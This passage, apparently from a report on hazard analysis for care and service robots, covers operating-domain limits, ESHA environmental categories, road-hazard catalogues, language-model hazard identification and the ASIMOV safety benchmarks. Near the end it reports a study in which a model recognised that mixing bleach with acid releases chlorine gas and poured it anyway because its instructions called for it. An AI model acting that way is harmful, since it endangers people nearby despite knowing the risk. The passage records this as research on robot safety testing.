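One team tried this on a robot that delivers small packages around a university building. Its first description of the operating domain excluded stairways and toilets and listed little more than rooms, corridors and a lift. In a HAZOP, the team then identified that some objects might be hard to detect. After choosing the robot's sensors, it added three such objects to the description: a cardboard box, a five-castor office chair and a transparent container. It also added details of the light's brightness and angle. The team then tested the sensors on the three objects, and no single sensor detected all of them in every kind of light.

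This is a sensible way to spend a limited budget, and the sensor tests gave the team evidence that discussion alone could not. But the method has been tried only once, as Osborne and Hawkins acknowledge. Like pruning, it is also circular, because the analysis meant to reveal missing detail starts from a description that lacks it. If nobody had suspected that transparent objects might cause problems, the team would have had no reason to test one.

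### Analysing what lies outside

Analysts still need to consider the states they exclude from the domain. Hawkins and colleagues divide their safety case into two claims, one about operation inside the defined context and one about operation outside it, because systems leave their domains unintentionally. Conditions may change without warning, the system may fail to detect the boundary, or it may detect the boundary when nobody is available to take over.

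Developers therefore describe the main features they expect outside the domain and look for hazards there using HAZOP or a similar method. This takes less work than a full analysis because the guidance allows generalisations and approximations, but it covers only what the team can imagine. For the guide robot, the team would replace the 59,184 excluded states with a few questions, such as what happens if the robot enters a bathroom.

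Developers must also show that the system can recognise the boundary. They consider the system approaching the boundary from inside, crossing it, approaching it from outside and re-entering. In each case they ask whether recognition could come too early or too late, whether it could be wrong, and whether the system could keep its conclusion for too long or not long enough. Asking these three questions in all four cases gives twelve prompts, which work much like guidewords.

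Because recognition is never perfect, the system usually needs a margin. In one of the guidance's examples, a drone can fly in winds below 15 km/h with gusts up to 20 km/h, but it uses 12 km/h as its limit. The system then works in a smaller domain than the one specified. Designers have to decide separately what it should do after crossing the boundary, such as stopping or calling for help.

### Limits that fail in use

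A care home can enforce some exclusions, for example by locking the kitchen, but it can't prevent every spill. If the company responds to the five-condition accident by also excluding wet floors and children, the total falls from 10,800 to 6,480 states and the accident no longer appears on the worksheet. It can still happen in the corridor, where a resident can drop a glass of water and a grandchild can run in. The exclusion would probably also be a weak legal defence, since both events are easy to foresee. Koopman and Fratrik ask for a rigorous justification that such an assumption is unlikely to be violated, and a notice at reception would not provide one.

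Other limits fail because the machine can't tell when it has reached them. A film of detergent may look like clean tile to the guide robot's camera, so the robot would need another source of information, such as the cleaners' timetable. Waymo's vehicles crossed a more visible boundary. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed with the US road safety regulator NHTSA, describes six events in April 2026 in which vehicles drove past ramp closure signs into planned freeway construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced countermeasures. On 18 May, seven vehicles in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. The company attributed the problem to vehicles failing to recognise the zones, giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. It restricted freeway driving again and resumed it in late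 June after updating the software.

Ryan and McDermid (2024), in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, think this kind of mismatch is inherent in machine learning. People describe a domain in terms of roads and weather, but a neural network processes arrays of numbers and may fail in places that no human description marks as difficult. Their example is an object detector that classified street art on a building as a bus. If they are right, a robot can fail even while it is inside its written domain. They propose probing the network to find the domain it can handle, but say they don't know how feasible this is.

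Conditions can also change during a task. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes an empty Waymo vehicle that detected flood water it might not be able to cross, on a road with a 40 mph limit, on 20 April 2026. The vehicle slowed down but kept going. That day Waymo began using weather controls and map changes to exclude times and places with a raised risk of flooding on faster roads, and it later recalled 3,791 driving systems. The new limit was based on flood risk, which the company could assess before a journey. Waymo's August filing still lists all rain as inside the domain but allows the company to adjust its operating parameters at various times. A published domain may therefore be wider than the one in force on a given day.

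Changes during a task are difficult for the guide robot to handle because a resident is leaning on it. The robot can safely decline a journey across a wet floor before setting out, but if the spill happens when they are halfway down the corridor, even stopping could make the resident stumble.

### Domains too narrow to be useful

A company could avoid many of these problems by excluding almost all operating conditions, but the product may then have little commercial value. Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot was a Level 3 system, which lets the driver look away from the road in set conditions but requires them to take over on request. According to Shakeri's summary, drivers could activate it only in heavy traffic on a German motorway, at up to 60 km/h, with at least two lanes, visible lane markings and no tunnel. It would hand back control if it encountered heavy rain, heavy fog or a construction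 site.

Mercedes has since paused the programme. TechSpot's *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now* attributes the decision to limited usability, rising costs and supplier changes. BMW then dropped its own 6,000-euro Level 3 option from the 7 Series. It cited limited customer benefit and a lack of demand, according to heise online's *Autonomous Driving*. Narrow domains were only part of the reason, since a cheaper system with the same limits might have sold better.

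The guide robot's makers face the same choice with each exclusion. They lose nothing by excluding the staircase if the robot runs on wheels, but excluding the bathroom removes a journey on which an unsteady resident may particularly need support. Care workers might then walk residents there themselves, which would give the home less reason to keep the robot. They might also send the robot to the bathroom anyway, even though its makers left that room out of the analysis.

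## Sorting the environment into categories that leave nothing out

Even if a company keeps its guide robot out of the kitchen and the bathroom, its analysts still have to work out what the robot may meet in the corridor. They can't list everything, because the next visitor may bring something new. Environmental Survey Hazard Analysis (ESHA), the method that Dogramadzi and colleagues devised after their robot waiter study, instead uses a short set of categories that should cover every possible feature of the environment. The analysts can work through all the categories and think of examples for each, even though they can never list every example.

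### The categories

An analyst who sorts features into kinds of things, such as chairs, dogs and cables, gets a list with no natural end. Dogramadzi and colleagues therefore sort them by abstract properties, such as the shape and movement that a robot's sensors would detect. Harper and Caleb-Solly later explained that, because the environment is unbounded, an analyst could derive a complete description only from the boundary of the robot.

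The scheme first separates the background from the things in it. The background is the place itself, such as its rooms and floors, and general conditions such as temperature. Everything else is an object with its own identity and state. Objects that move purposefully are agents, and the rest are obstacles or simple objects. Most of the table's examples come from the list the master's student in Bristol drew up for a care home.

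| Class | Category | Care-home examples |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental features | Terrain areas | Corridor, lift |
| Environmental features | Terrain surfaces | Carpet, polished tile |
| Environmental features | Terrain features | Walls, full-height mirrors |
| Environmental features | Ambient conditions | Artificial light, humidity, leaking gas |
| Environmental features | Other features | Anything that the four categories above miss |
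| Obstacles and simple objects | Point obstacles | Lamps, a noisy washing machine |
| Obstacles and simple objects | Linear obstacles | Appliance cables, carpet edges |
| Obstacles and simple objects | Surface obstacles | Spilt food, detergent on the floor |
| Obstacles and simple objects | Volumetric, stationary and immovable | Bookcases |
| Obstacles and simple objects | Volumetric, stationary but movable | Small chairs, waste bins |
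| Obstacles and simple objects | Volumetric, moving without purpose | Rolling balls, things falling off tables |
| Agents | Automatic systems | Automatic doors |
| Agents | Autonomous systems and other robots | Cleaning robots |
| Agents | Animals | Cats, guide dogs |
| Agents | Humans | Care workers, people on stretchers |

A point obstacle can be large. The student classed washing machines as point obstacles for their noise and cookers for their smell, presumably because a sensor might trace either to a single spot. The two machine categories, automatic and autonomous systems, differ in whether the machine can handle non-mission interactions. Dogramadzi and colleagues separate people from animals by sentience, using the word in an unusual sense that excludes dogs.

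The original scheme subdivides only volumetric obstacles by movement, so it does not prompt analysts to consider a moving line, such as the lead between a dog and its owner. Harper's (2022) slides, *Perspectives on Functional Safety Assurance of Construction Robots and their Human-Robot Interaction*, fix this by treating shape and movement as separate properties of every object. They also include noise, air quality and electromagnetic interference among the ambient conditions.

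### From a staircase to safety measures

Harper summarises the procedure in three steps. Analysts survey the environment for every feature that might require an interaction, whether or not anyone intended the interaction. For each feature, they identify what the robot has to do, either for its mission or to survive. They then work out which harmful events could occur, what the robot must do to avoid them, and which design features it needs to do so.

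Dogramadzi and colleagues supply a checklist with one part for each of the three classes. Each part has a series of questions for the analysts and examples they can add to. The analysts record their answers on a worksheet with seven columns, which are shown here as rows with the student's entry for a staircase.

| Worksheet column | What the analysts write | Staircase entry |
|---|---|---|
| Reference number | A number for the entry | 1 |
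| Object | The environmental feature, obstacle or agent | Staircase |
| Interaction details | What the robot does about it in normal operation | The wheeled robot cannot climb stairs, so it treats them as a wall |
| Interaction failure type or keyword | How the interaction could go wrong | The robot fails to notice the stairs |
| Interaction failure details | The failure described more exactly | The robot tries to go forward |
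| Consequence | The harm or damage that could follow | The robot falls downstairs, hits the user, or damages itself or property; a wheel that keeps spinning burns someone |
| Safety measures | Ways to make the harm less likely or less severe | Twelve measures of three types |

The student sorted the twelve measures into the three types used in the international standards for robots. Inherent measures are passive constraints or built-in properties, and the student's six include safer wheel materials, soft covers on the stair edges, a baby gate and a care home without stairs. Safeguards are active functions of the robot, and the student's five include a protective stop, a sensor that points at the floor and a compass to detect that the robot is falling. The third type is instructions, and the student suggested one, teaching users that the robot cannot climb stairs.

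The suggestions vary in quality. A tilt sensor would be a more natural way to detect a fall than a compass, which measures heading. A care-home manager might object that a gate across the stairs could slow an evacuation. Dogramadzi and colleagues acknowledge that an expert might challenge the assumptions behind some of the student's entries. Even so, a designer could turn this entry into a usable requirement, for example that the robot must detect a drop in the floor and stop before reaching it. The invented company needs that requirement too, because it has excluded staircases from its guide robot's domain only on the assumption that staff keep the doors shut.

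The entry also omits a possible fall by the resident, which may be the worst consequence. A resident walks with one hand on the robot and may follow it over the edge. A floor sensor and a protective stop would guard against this as well, but soft stair edges and better wheels would do little to protect the resident. A team that hadn't thought of the resident falling might therefore settle for measures that mainly protect the robot.

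Another group, analysing a search-and-rescue robot, used more general keywords for the failure column: "failure to interact", "too little interaction" and "too much interaction". These work much like HAZOP's "no", "less" and "more". For a robot that should approach a burning room, the group used them to identify three possible failures, which were never finding the fire, stopping too far away and driving into the flames.

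### Complete categories, unfinished lists

The claim that ESHA leaves nothing out applies to its categories. Dogramadzi and colleagues wanted full coverage at some level of abstraction, and left it to the analysts to supply all reasonably foreseeable examples for a particular robot and place. If F is the set of all features and C₁ to Cₙ are the categories, the scheme is complete when

C₁ ∪ C₂ ∪ … ∪ Cₙ = F

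which means that every feature belongs to at least one category. The categories are also disjoint if no feature belongs to two of them. The easiest way to get both properties is to divide things by whether they have some property or lack it. Every object either moves or does not, and nothing that anyone finds in a care home could refute that. The oxygen tubing missing from the student's list is a linear obstacle whether or not anybody has thought of it.

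*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) makes a similar distinction between accidents and the hazards that lead to them. Developers can describe accidents generically, by severity and number of people affected, and can fairly easily justify the claim that those categories are complete. Hazards, such as a robot misclassifying a point on its route, depend much more on the particular system and even the particular mission.

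Completeness of this sort is easy to achieve, however. A scheme with the single category "everything" is complete but does not help analysts. ESHA has a small version of that category in "other features", which Dogramadzi and colleagues added because the other four background categories do not cover every possibility. They concede that it gives analysts no positive guidance, but argue that it at least reminds them to look for exceptions. They also admit that their choice of categories is arbitrary as far as completeness goes. The categories are therefore worth having only if they help people think of hazards they would otherwise miss.

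Some categories probably do help analysts think of hazards. "Linear obstacle" is a good prompt in a care home because it brings together cables, carpet edges, doorsteps and tubing, which have little in common except that a wheel or a foot can catch on them. "Human" is a weaker prompt, since nobody designing a guide robot forgets about people and the difficulty lies in predicting what they will do. *Understanding Gaps in Standards, Regulations and Training Needs for Healthcare Professionals* (Caleb-Solly, 2022) lists hazards that care experts raised for a robot that helps people to stand and walk. For example, a user with arthritis may want to stop but be unable to let go of the handles, or a user may let go suddenly when the phone rings. Both hazards belong under "human", but an engineer reading that heading would be unlikely to think of either.

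The categories are more clearly useful to an assessor. Harper and Caleb-Solly say ESHA can supply part of the objective evidence a manufacturer needs, by helping analysts show that they considered every category even where they cannot show that they found every instance. An assessor who knows nothing about the building can see that a worksheet has no linear obstacles, but noticing that tubing is missing from a list of cables and carpet edges requires knowledge of care homes.

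Keeping the categories from overlapping is harder in practice. The student listed water on the floor both as an ambient condition and as a surface obstacle, loudspeakers as both points and lines, and clutter as both a surface and a volume. Automatic doors are listed with walls as terrain features, though they also fit the definition of an automatic system. The search-and-rescue group put stairs under areas, surfaces and linear obstacles. Duplicates do little harm when one team works through the whole scheme, and may help, because an analyst who forgets the water under one heading may remember it under another. But if the team members divide the headings among themselves, each may leave the water for someone else to consider.

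Researchers in automated driving often describe traffic scenes with a different scheme, the six-layer model. Its layers are the road network with its signs and signals, roadside structures, temporary changes to either of these, moving objects, environmental conditions, and digital information such as messages between vehicles. These layers reflect what things do in traffic, whereas ESHA's categories largely reflect how things look to a sensor. The layer for temporary changes prompts an analyst to think of roadworks, which would be spread across several ESHA categories, and digital information would probably fall under ESHA's "other features". But ESHA distinguishes a ball from a dog, which the six-layer model puts in the same layer. The six-layer model mainly describes scenes, so an analyst who uses it still has to think of the items in each layer and needs a procedure for asking what could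 go wrong with each one.

### What the trials found

Dogramadzi and colleagues first tried ESHA with other people in September 2011, at a workshop in Bristol for INTRO, a European project that trained young robotics researchers. A group of four spent less than two hours applying it to the robot waiter. In the earlier guideword analysis, a spilt drink was the result of a failure. The group asked what would happen when the robot drove through one. It might slip and fall over, or lose track of its position because it estimates distance from the turning of its wheels. The group also found that a doorstep could tip the robot onto somebody. Dogramadzi and colleagues judged that a longer session would have produced many more safety requirements.

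The participants found the worksheet confusing. They needed help from the method's inventors to finish, ignored the column for interaction failure details, and had to be told that "interaction details" meant normal operation. One session became "a little chaotic" because people started new rows before completing the old ones. ESHA's inventors had intended the survey to be independent of the robot's mission, to avoid bias, but participants could not picture the relevant situations without knowing roughly what the robot was for.

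At the same workshop, another group, none of whom had training in hazard analysis, tried the method on a robot that would search a collapsed building with a human rescuer and help to clear rubble. They proposed inventive ways to stop the robot from driving over a vertical drop, including hooks on its back to catch the edge and an explosive bolt to anchor it. Their published notes end at surface obstacles and don't list volumetric obstacles or agents, although the robot's job was to find people. One advantage of the method is that anyone can find such gaps by comparing the notes with ESHA's categories. A lack of expertise was harder to remedy. In some of the search-and-rescue work, neither the researchers nor their supervisors knew enough about rescue operations to be confident that they had identified the right hazards.

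The student's 2012 study of a guide robot was the most extensive of the early trials. It went more smoothly, partly because most people know what a home contains. Several fellow students and supervisors joined some of the sessions, but the study was one person's dissertation and lacked the team of experts that industry would use. It also covered only part of the environment.

None of these trials was a complete analysis. Dogramadzi and colleagues tried several applications at a shallow level to see early on whether the categories made sense, and planned one full ESHA later to test the claim of comprehensiveness. Until then, they relied on feedback, reasoning that analysts would complain if the categories got in their way. The analysts complained mainly about the form, which is mildly encouraging, but people can find categories helpful and still overlook a serious hazard while using them.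 No trial compared ESHA with another method on the same robot or counted the hazards that each missed, so there is little evidence that ESHA finds more hazards than a good brainstorm would.

Later trials leave much the same doubt. The University of York's *Assistive robots in healthcare* mentions a February 2020 poster that combined ESHA with task analysis, and a tutorial on ESHA at the European Robotics Forum in Málaga that March. Harper and Caleb-Solly say that participants in such workshops generally responded positively, but that the responses were verbal and anecdotal, and that most participants were robotics academics and students with no background in safety assurance.

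### Looking for a formal basis

By 2021, Harper and Caleb-Solly had a more fundamental objection to the original guidewords. The categories seemed reasonable, but nobody had derived them from first principles, so nobody could prove they were complete. ESHA was attractive mainly because it would let a manufacturer demonstrate coverage objectively, and an informal scheme gave only weak support for that.

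They looked for a remedy in ontology, the classification of what kinds of things exist and how they relate. A suitable ontology would need to describe wholes and their parts, boundaries, events, and how agents cause things to happen. Its types would also have to be complete, to ensure coverage, and disjoint, to keep the analysis manageable. If a feature could belong to any combination of ESHA's 15 categories, there would be 2¹⁵ − 1, or 32,767, ways to classify it, compared with 15 if it could belong to only one.

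They planned three layers:

- A foundational ontology would define the most basic types of entity.
- Domain ontologies would define the concepts of a field, such as roads or system safety.
- Application ontologies would cover particular products, such as assistive robots or driverless vehicles.

Harper and Caleb-Solly had hoped to take the foundational layer from existing work, but none of the candidates met all their requirements. They found that some types in the computer scientist John Sowa's ontology inherited conflicting definitions because they counted as both physical and abstract. Basic Formal Ontology covers only particular things, such as this staircase, and has no types for universals, such as being a staircase. They chose the Unified Foundational Ontology because it had the most useful features, and proposed to modify it.

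One modification concerns the division of individual things into those that are wholly present whenever they exist, such as a chair, and those that unfold over time, such as a fall. Harper and Caleb-Solly judged this division neither complete nor disjoint, so they proposed adding two types from a 1970 scheme by the philosopher Eddy Zemach. Zemach's scheme classifies an entity by whether it has bounds in space and whether it has bounds in time, so every entity falls into exactly one of four types.

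A formal treatment of events would fill a gap in the original guidewords, which cover objects and conditions. A fire drill or a change of shift at the care home has no obvious place among them, even though either could fill the corridor with hurrying people. The student had to list "things falling off tables", an event, as a volumetric obstacle. Harper and Caleb-Solly also wanted to include boundaries that exist only by convention, such as the centre line of a road or the doorway between two rooms, because people and machines may change their behaviour there. A resident might let go of the guide robot at the bedroom door, even if the robot's sensors register no obstacle there.

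### Permutations return

Harper and Caleb-Solly expected that they could complete the foundational layer, though they called this an informal judgement. They were less hopeful about the domain layer, where the abstract types have to describe real things, because the same parts can make many different wholes. A published taxonomy of material entities might serve as a catalogue of the ways to combine parts, but they thought the catalogue for any one domain could be extremely large and might never end, as with the roads that one could build from bends and junctions.

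Care homes have the same problem on a smaller scale. A tea trolley may have a tray on top, a cloth hanging over the side and a bag on the handle, and a robot that scans at ankle height may detect only the wheels. With ten kinds of part, joined in chains of one to five, there are 10 + 10² + 10³ + 10⁴ + 10⁵, or 111,110, possible arrangements. Harper and Caleb-Solly had turned to ontology partly because the number of combinations could make ESHA impractical, and they expected the combinations to reappear at the next level down.

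They still saw an advantage in knowing where the analysis was incomplete. In their terms, the ontology would turn "unknown unknowns" into "known unknowns", which engineers can at least manage. Suppose the guide robot's team has a category for wheeled objects with things attached to them, and records that it examined only a few examples. The designers can then write a cautious requirement for the whole category, such as keeping half a metre away from anything on wheels. Without the category, nobody would know the requirement was needed. However, the record doesn't show how likely an unexamined trolley is to cause an accident, and a robot that must stay half a metre from everything on wheels may be unable to use a narrow corridor.

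Harper and Caleb-Solly planned to publish each part of the ontology as they completed it, and eventually an ESHA handbook. In September 2022 Caleb-Solly still cited the 2021 paper for the ontology, and in November Harper presented the original guidewords with small changes. It is unclear whether anyone has since completed the ontology or published a full ESHA of a commercial robot.

Caleb-Solly and Harper also gave ESHA somewhat different roles. Caleb-Solly listed it alongside HAZOP and SHARD, which deal with internal and mission-related failures, and System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which deals with hazards from complex system designs. Harper advised builders to carry out an ESHA or something equivalent, "not older methods", as there is no safety standard specifically for construction robots. The role Caleb-Solly gave ESHA fits the evidence better, because ESHA has no guidewords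 for a worn brake and its inventors meant analysts to merge its results with those of a conventional analysis.

### One feature at a time

Disjoint categories give each feature only one label, but several features can still occur together. In the guide robot's five-condition accident, the wet floor belongs under surface obstacles, and the running child and the unsteady resident belong under humans. The worn brake is an internal fault and the escorting is a task, so neither has a category. A team could therefore fill in every category correctly and still not find the accident.

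The separate entries could even make it more likely. An analyst would probably write under "child" that the robot may hit the child and should brake hard, and under "water on the floor" that the robot may skid and should travel slowly. Both measures are sensible, but hard braking is dangerous on a wet floor when somebody is leaning on the robot. The analyst would notice this only by reading the two entries together and remembering the resident.

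Experienced analysts would often consider what else is present along with the object. A care worker on the team might ask who is holding on to the robot when it brakes, and the need to explain the robot's mission to the workshop participants suggests that people naturally picture whole situations. But the worksheet has a column for one object and none for what else is present. *Safety Assessment Review of a Dressing Assistance Robot* (2021), from the University of the West of England, finds that it is also hard to cover everything with HAZOP or STPA, because so many things can vary around an assistive robot and human behaviour is uncertain.

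A team could add the missing column, but the analysis would take much longer. Fifteen categories form 120 pairs, including pairs within a category, such as a resident and a child, and the examples in those categories form many more. At five minutes each, the student's 32 kinds of obstacle and simple object would take two hours and forty minutes to examine singly. Their 496 pairs would take about 41 hours, and their 4,960 groups of three about 413 hours. These totals exclude people, pets and worn brakes.

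## Finding concrete hazards with experts, recordings and language models

A category such as "linear obstacle" reminds an analyst to look for something, but somebody still has to know that care-home residents may trail oxygen tubing. That knowledge can come from people who know the place, from recordings and reports of past events, or from a language model trained on other people's writing. Each source has different gaps, so a team has good reason to use more than one.

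### What experts know and overlook

*The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) divides competence in safety analysis into five parts: knowledge of how the system works, knowledge of standards, experience of how systems fail in service, understanding of where the system is used, and judgement about risk. Few people are strong in all five. A certified safety engineer may know the standard for care robots thoroughly but have never watched a resident with dementia get out of a chair.

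The guide robot's makers would therefore want a care worker and a cleaner at the workshop as well as engineers. Even with them there, the workshop may miss hazards that arise from how people use and interact with the robot. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) describes established techniques that rely heavily on expert brainstorming as less suited to capturing such hazards.

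Experts may also overlook actions that seem too simple to go wrong. *InSight-R* (2025), a study of nuclear control rooms, compared the operator errors that experts would normally pick with those suggested by recorded data. The expert approach tended to miss actions that were simple but highly variable. The paper inferred the experts' choices from their usual practice instead of testing them directly, but the finding is plausible. Residents might switch hands on the guide robot dozens of times a day, for example, and a care worker may never mention it because it nearly always goes well.

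### A catalogue of road hazards

Czarnecki (2026), in *Systematizing the Unusual*, built a catalogue of road hazards from public recordings, using a method called GOBI that works in two directions. In the first, the analyst starts from an ontology of the road environment, which lists elements such as trailers, traffic lights and manholes. The analyst combines these with guidewords, as in a HAZOP, but applies them to the surroundings instead of a design. Combining "exploding" with "manhole", for example, identifies a real hazard. New York's fire department had nearly 4,000 dispatches for manhole explosions between 2009 and 2018, or about one a day.

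The list has 98 guidewords, including "unsecured", "fishtailing" and "pranking". Applying them to a hundred elements would produce 9,800 combinations, so analysts discard the implausible ones and may discard a real hazard because they failed to imagine how it could occur. Analysts used GPT-4 and GPT-5 to help propose hazards and to draft the first analyses.

The second direction starts from recordings. For each hazard, the analyst searches the web and social media for videos or images that show it. The analyst searches by text first, then by image to find similar scenes, sometimes using an AI-generated picture of the hazard. The analyst has to confirm that each recording is authentic, for example by finding a news report of the event. These searches often turn up other hazards, which the analyst adds to the catalogue and which sometimes suggest new guidewords.

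The labels record the place, time, camera, light, weather, road and traffic. They also give the start, end, contributing factors and consequences of every hazardous condition. In one dashcam video from Burlington, Ontario, a truck's tyre bursts and the truck veers into oncoming traffic. The label lists 11 hazardous conditions in less than four seconds, including the burst tyre, a cloud of dust, loose vehicle parts and an emergency manoeuvre. The recording shows these conditions together and in order, while a worksheet with one row for each object would separate them. Czarnecki found that vision-language models, which interpret images as well as text, often misidentified objects or missed cues in such scenes, and kept skilled people in charge of labelling.

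The catalogue contains 347 hazardous conditions, with 893 videos and 344 images, mostly from the United States and Canada. It sorts the conditions into 32 groups under four headings: environment, foreign objects, road, and traffic. About 100 conditions came from the first pass with guidewords. The other 250 or so came from the recordings, and they include many that most workshops would probably miss, such as a skydiver landing on the road or a pedestrian climbing out of a manhole.

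Recordings therefore more than tripled the list, but this overstates their advantage. The analyst used them second, already knew from the guidewords what to search for, and might have found some of the same hazards with a longer first pass. The total also depends on how finely the analyst divides hazards. Manholes have 11 entries, and a dump truck with its bucket raised appears twice in slightly different words. The list also includes ordinary offences such as speeding. Czarnecki did not compare the catalogue with existing lists, such as the extensive ones in UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, so the 250 hazards were new to this project but may not have been new to the industry.

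People share videos of striking events, so analysts can use dashcam collections to find rare hazards but not to estimate how common they are. It is easy to find footage of people riding on the outside of cars, but not of an earthquake from a car on a bridge. Most of the recordings show human drivers, so analysts learn little from them about mistakes only an automated vehicle would make. Czarnecki accepts that the catalogue is incomplete and will need continual additions.

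The guide robot's team has no comparable archive, because few people film care-home corridors and residents' privacy would limit sharing. It could use the home's records of falls instead. Written reports are also biased. *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (2026) notes that a voluntary database of aviation incidents over-represents hazards that somebody noticed and survived. Likewise, a resident who stumbles unseen and recovers leaves no record.

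### How language models compare with engineers

A language model can produce a long list of hazards in minutes, and several studies have examined how good the entries are. In *SAFARI*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 3,000 cases that certified engineers had analysed in industrial workshops. All the cases concern the same malfunction, a car producing drive force when it should not, but they differ in manoeuvre, road, weather, speed and surrounding traffic.

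Nine language models had to describe the hazardous event, the resulting hazard and the people at risk, and then rate the risk. Each prompt included three worked examples, and one version also told the model to write out its reasoning first. A tenth model scored how closely the descriptions matched the engineers' descriptions. On a sample of 180 outputs, its scores correlated closely with those of certified engineers.

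The models identified the people at risk almost perfectly, but their best score on the chain of events leading to harm was 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. This seems inconsistent with Wu and colleagues' statement that the models generally did well at this part. The models usually named the malfunction and the collision but left out the bend, the slippery surface or the poor visibility. In one example, the engineers described a car that accelerates on a downhill road and hits a vehicle 33 metres ahead, while the model described a straight road and gave no distance.

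This is a serious fault in an open environment, because the missing details distinguish one situated state from another. The test may be partly at fault, though, since the paper's summary of that scenario gives the distance but mentions no slope, and the model may have lost marks for failing to guess one. The models did even worse at rating risk. A few simple rules that Wu and colleagues wrote for comparison assigned the final risk class better than five of the 18 combinations of model and prompt.

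*SAFARI* cannot show whether a model found something the engineers had missed, because it uses the engineers' answers as the standard. It also supplies the malfunction and the situation, so it tests how well a model describes a hazard that someone has already pointed out. Models have done poorly when left to search for hazards alone. In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* (2026), only 19 to 37 per cent of the scenarios that models generated were semantically valid, and their safeguards relied heavily on procedures. Newer models would probably do better on both tests.

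More structure in the prompt seems to help. *ARGOS* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts with an instruction to a household robot, such as delivering hot soup while a child is playing. A program picks out the risk factors, here the child and the delivery, and looks up the physical properties of each in rules that experts wrote. For example, a child moves suddenly and unpredictably, and a delivery has to stay steady. The program then prompts a language model to describe how these properties could interact. In this case, the model's answer was that the robot brakes hard to avoid the child, and the soup spills and scalds the child.

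This is close to the guide robot's problem, in which braking for a child endangers the resident leaning on the robot. Chen and colleagues combined up to three factors at a time to turn 48 starting situations into 365 hazard scenarios. Human judges and another language model both rated these above the output of two simpler prompts. One of those prompts, which only told the model to reason about physics step by step, produced many scenarios with much the same meaning. But the rules limit the results, because the model considers a property that the experts left out only if it happens to supply that property itself.

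None of these studies measured completeness. Wu and colleagues measured agreement with engineers, and Chen and colleagues measured the quality of the scenarios they generated. The aviation study scored its scenarios by their similarity to past events, which penalises plausible hazards that have never occurred, as the paper acknowledges.

*Autonomous VR-Based Risk Detection for Situational Awareness in Dangerous Settings* (2026) comes closest to measuring completeness. The researchers placed 19 hazards in a scene for GPT-4o to find. It found 18 and missed a gas cylinder hidden behind another object. It also made four false reports, of which two described things that were not there and two mislabelled real hazards. The 95 per cent detection rate is impressive for an old model, but it covers only hazards that the researchers had thought to place.

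### Testing the models that run robots

Some robots now use foundation models, large general-purpose AI models, to decide what to do. These robots may have to recognise dangers that no analyst listed. Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmark tests this ability. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version, which contained 500,000 situations based on real scenes and hospital injury reports.

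*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) describes the second version, which is smaller and has more careful labels. The researchers started from injury reports that about 100 American hospitals supply to a national database. One model turned each report into a short scenario and an action that a robot might take, and a second model could send back drafts that were unclear or strayed from the report. In one scenario, a three-year-old has a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth, and the proposed action is to tell her. The model under test then answers multiple-choice questions about the most likely injury, its severity and the effect of the action. Five people answered the same questions to establish the correct answers, and the researchers dropped scenarios on which the five disagreed too much.

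This process produced 319 text scenarios. Image and video generators supplied two more sets:

- 287 videos, each five to ten seconds long, show a safe situation becoming unsafe. The model has to say when a robot could last have prevented the injury.
- 164 pictures each come with a limit on what the robot can do, such as a maximum load. The model has to point to objects without breaking the limit.

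In September 2025, the leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, all since replaced, identified the most likely injury in an average of 92.3 per cent of text scenarios. The top score for judging the effect of an action was 74 per cent. The models were worse at recognising risks in videos than in text, and they broke a robot's stated limits in 38.6 to 75 per cent of the picture tests.

The newest version, ASIMOV-Agentic, came out in July 2026 with Google's Gemini Robotics 2 models. It tests the model that plans a robot's work and delegates the movements to another model. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) says the planner must refuse unsafe actions, predict whether a task is possible and ask for human help when uncertain. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that Google's new planner beats its predecessor and other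 leading models on two related tests, one of following safety instructions and one of detecting people nearby.

High scores on ASIMOV's injury questions show that a model can recognise a danger in a description written to contain one, but they show less about whether it would notice the danger in a busy corridor. The researchers also dropped scenarios on which people disagreed, which removed ambiguous cases, where a second opinion might be most useful. A model that recognises a hazard may also fail to avoid it. *SayDo* (2026) tested leading models in conversation and in control of a simulated robot, and found that they had flagged the hazard before acting in 73 per cent of the unsafe episodes. One model noted in its reasoning that pouring bleach into hydrochloric acid would release chlorine gas, but still poured it because the instructions called for it.

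### Combining the three sources

A team that uses all three sources has to decide which to use first. Siddique argues that engineers who review a language model's list search less widely for hazards. They spend their time checking its entries, and they doubt hazards they thought of themselves if the list omits them. Managers who have seen the list produced in minutes may also allow less time for review.

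Siddique illustrates this with an engineer who would find 85 per cent of the hazards alone and a model that would find 65 per cent. Together they find 68 per cent if the engineer reviews the model's list under time pressure, but 90 per cent if the engineer works first and the model then looks for gaps. Siddique chose the inputs for illustration, and nobody has measured them in safety work. It is still plausible that more hazards are found when the engineer works first, because people in other fields are known to rely too heavily on automated advice. Working first also takes the engineer little extra effort.

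A procedure for the guide robot could therefore run as follows:

1. An engineer writes a short description of the robot, its tasks and its operating domain, and checks it with the care home. The tool in Fraunhofer IKS's *From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to Reliable Hazard Identification* includes a similar check before it generates any hazards.
2. Engineers and care staff list hazards separately, category by category, before they see any output from a model.
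3. One analyst searches fall records and any available recordings, and adds new guidewords or categories that they suggest.
4. A language model makes its own list from the description, then reads the human lists and looks for gaps. Each entry states the feature, the task, the robot's condition, what else is present and the possible harm. The model also lists missing facts that could change its answer, a step that *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) includes for household commands.
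5. The team merges the lists, records the source of each entry and asks the care staff to review the result.

The invented entries below show the decisions involved in the last step, for the robot that its makers keep off the stairs.

| Candidate hazard | Source | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Oxygen tubing behind a resident catches in the robot's wheel | Care worker | Keep |
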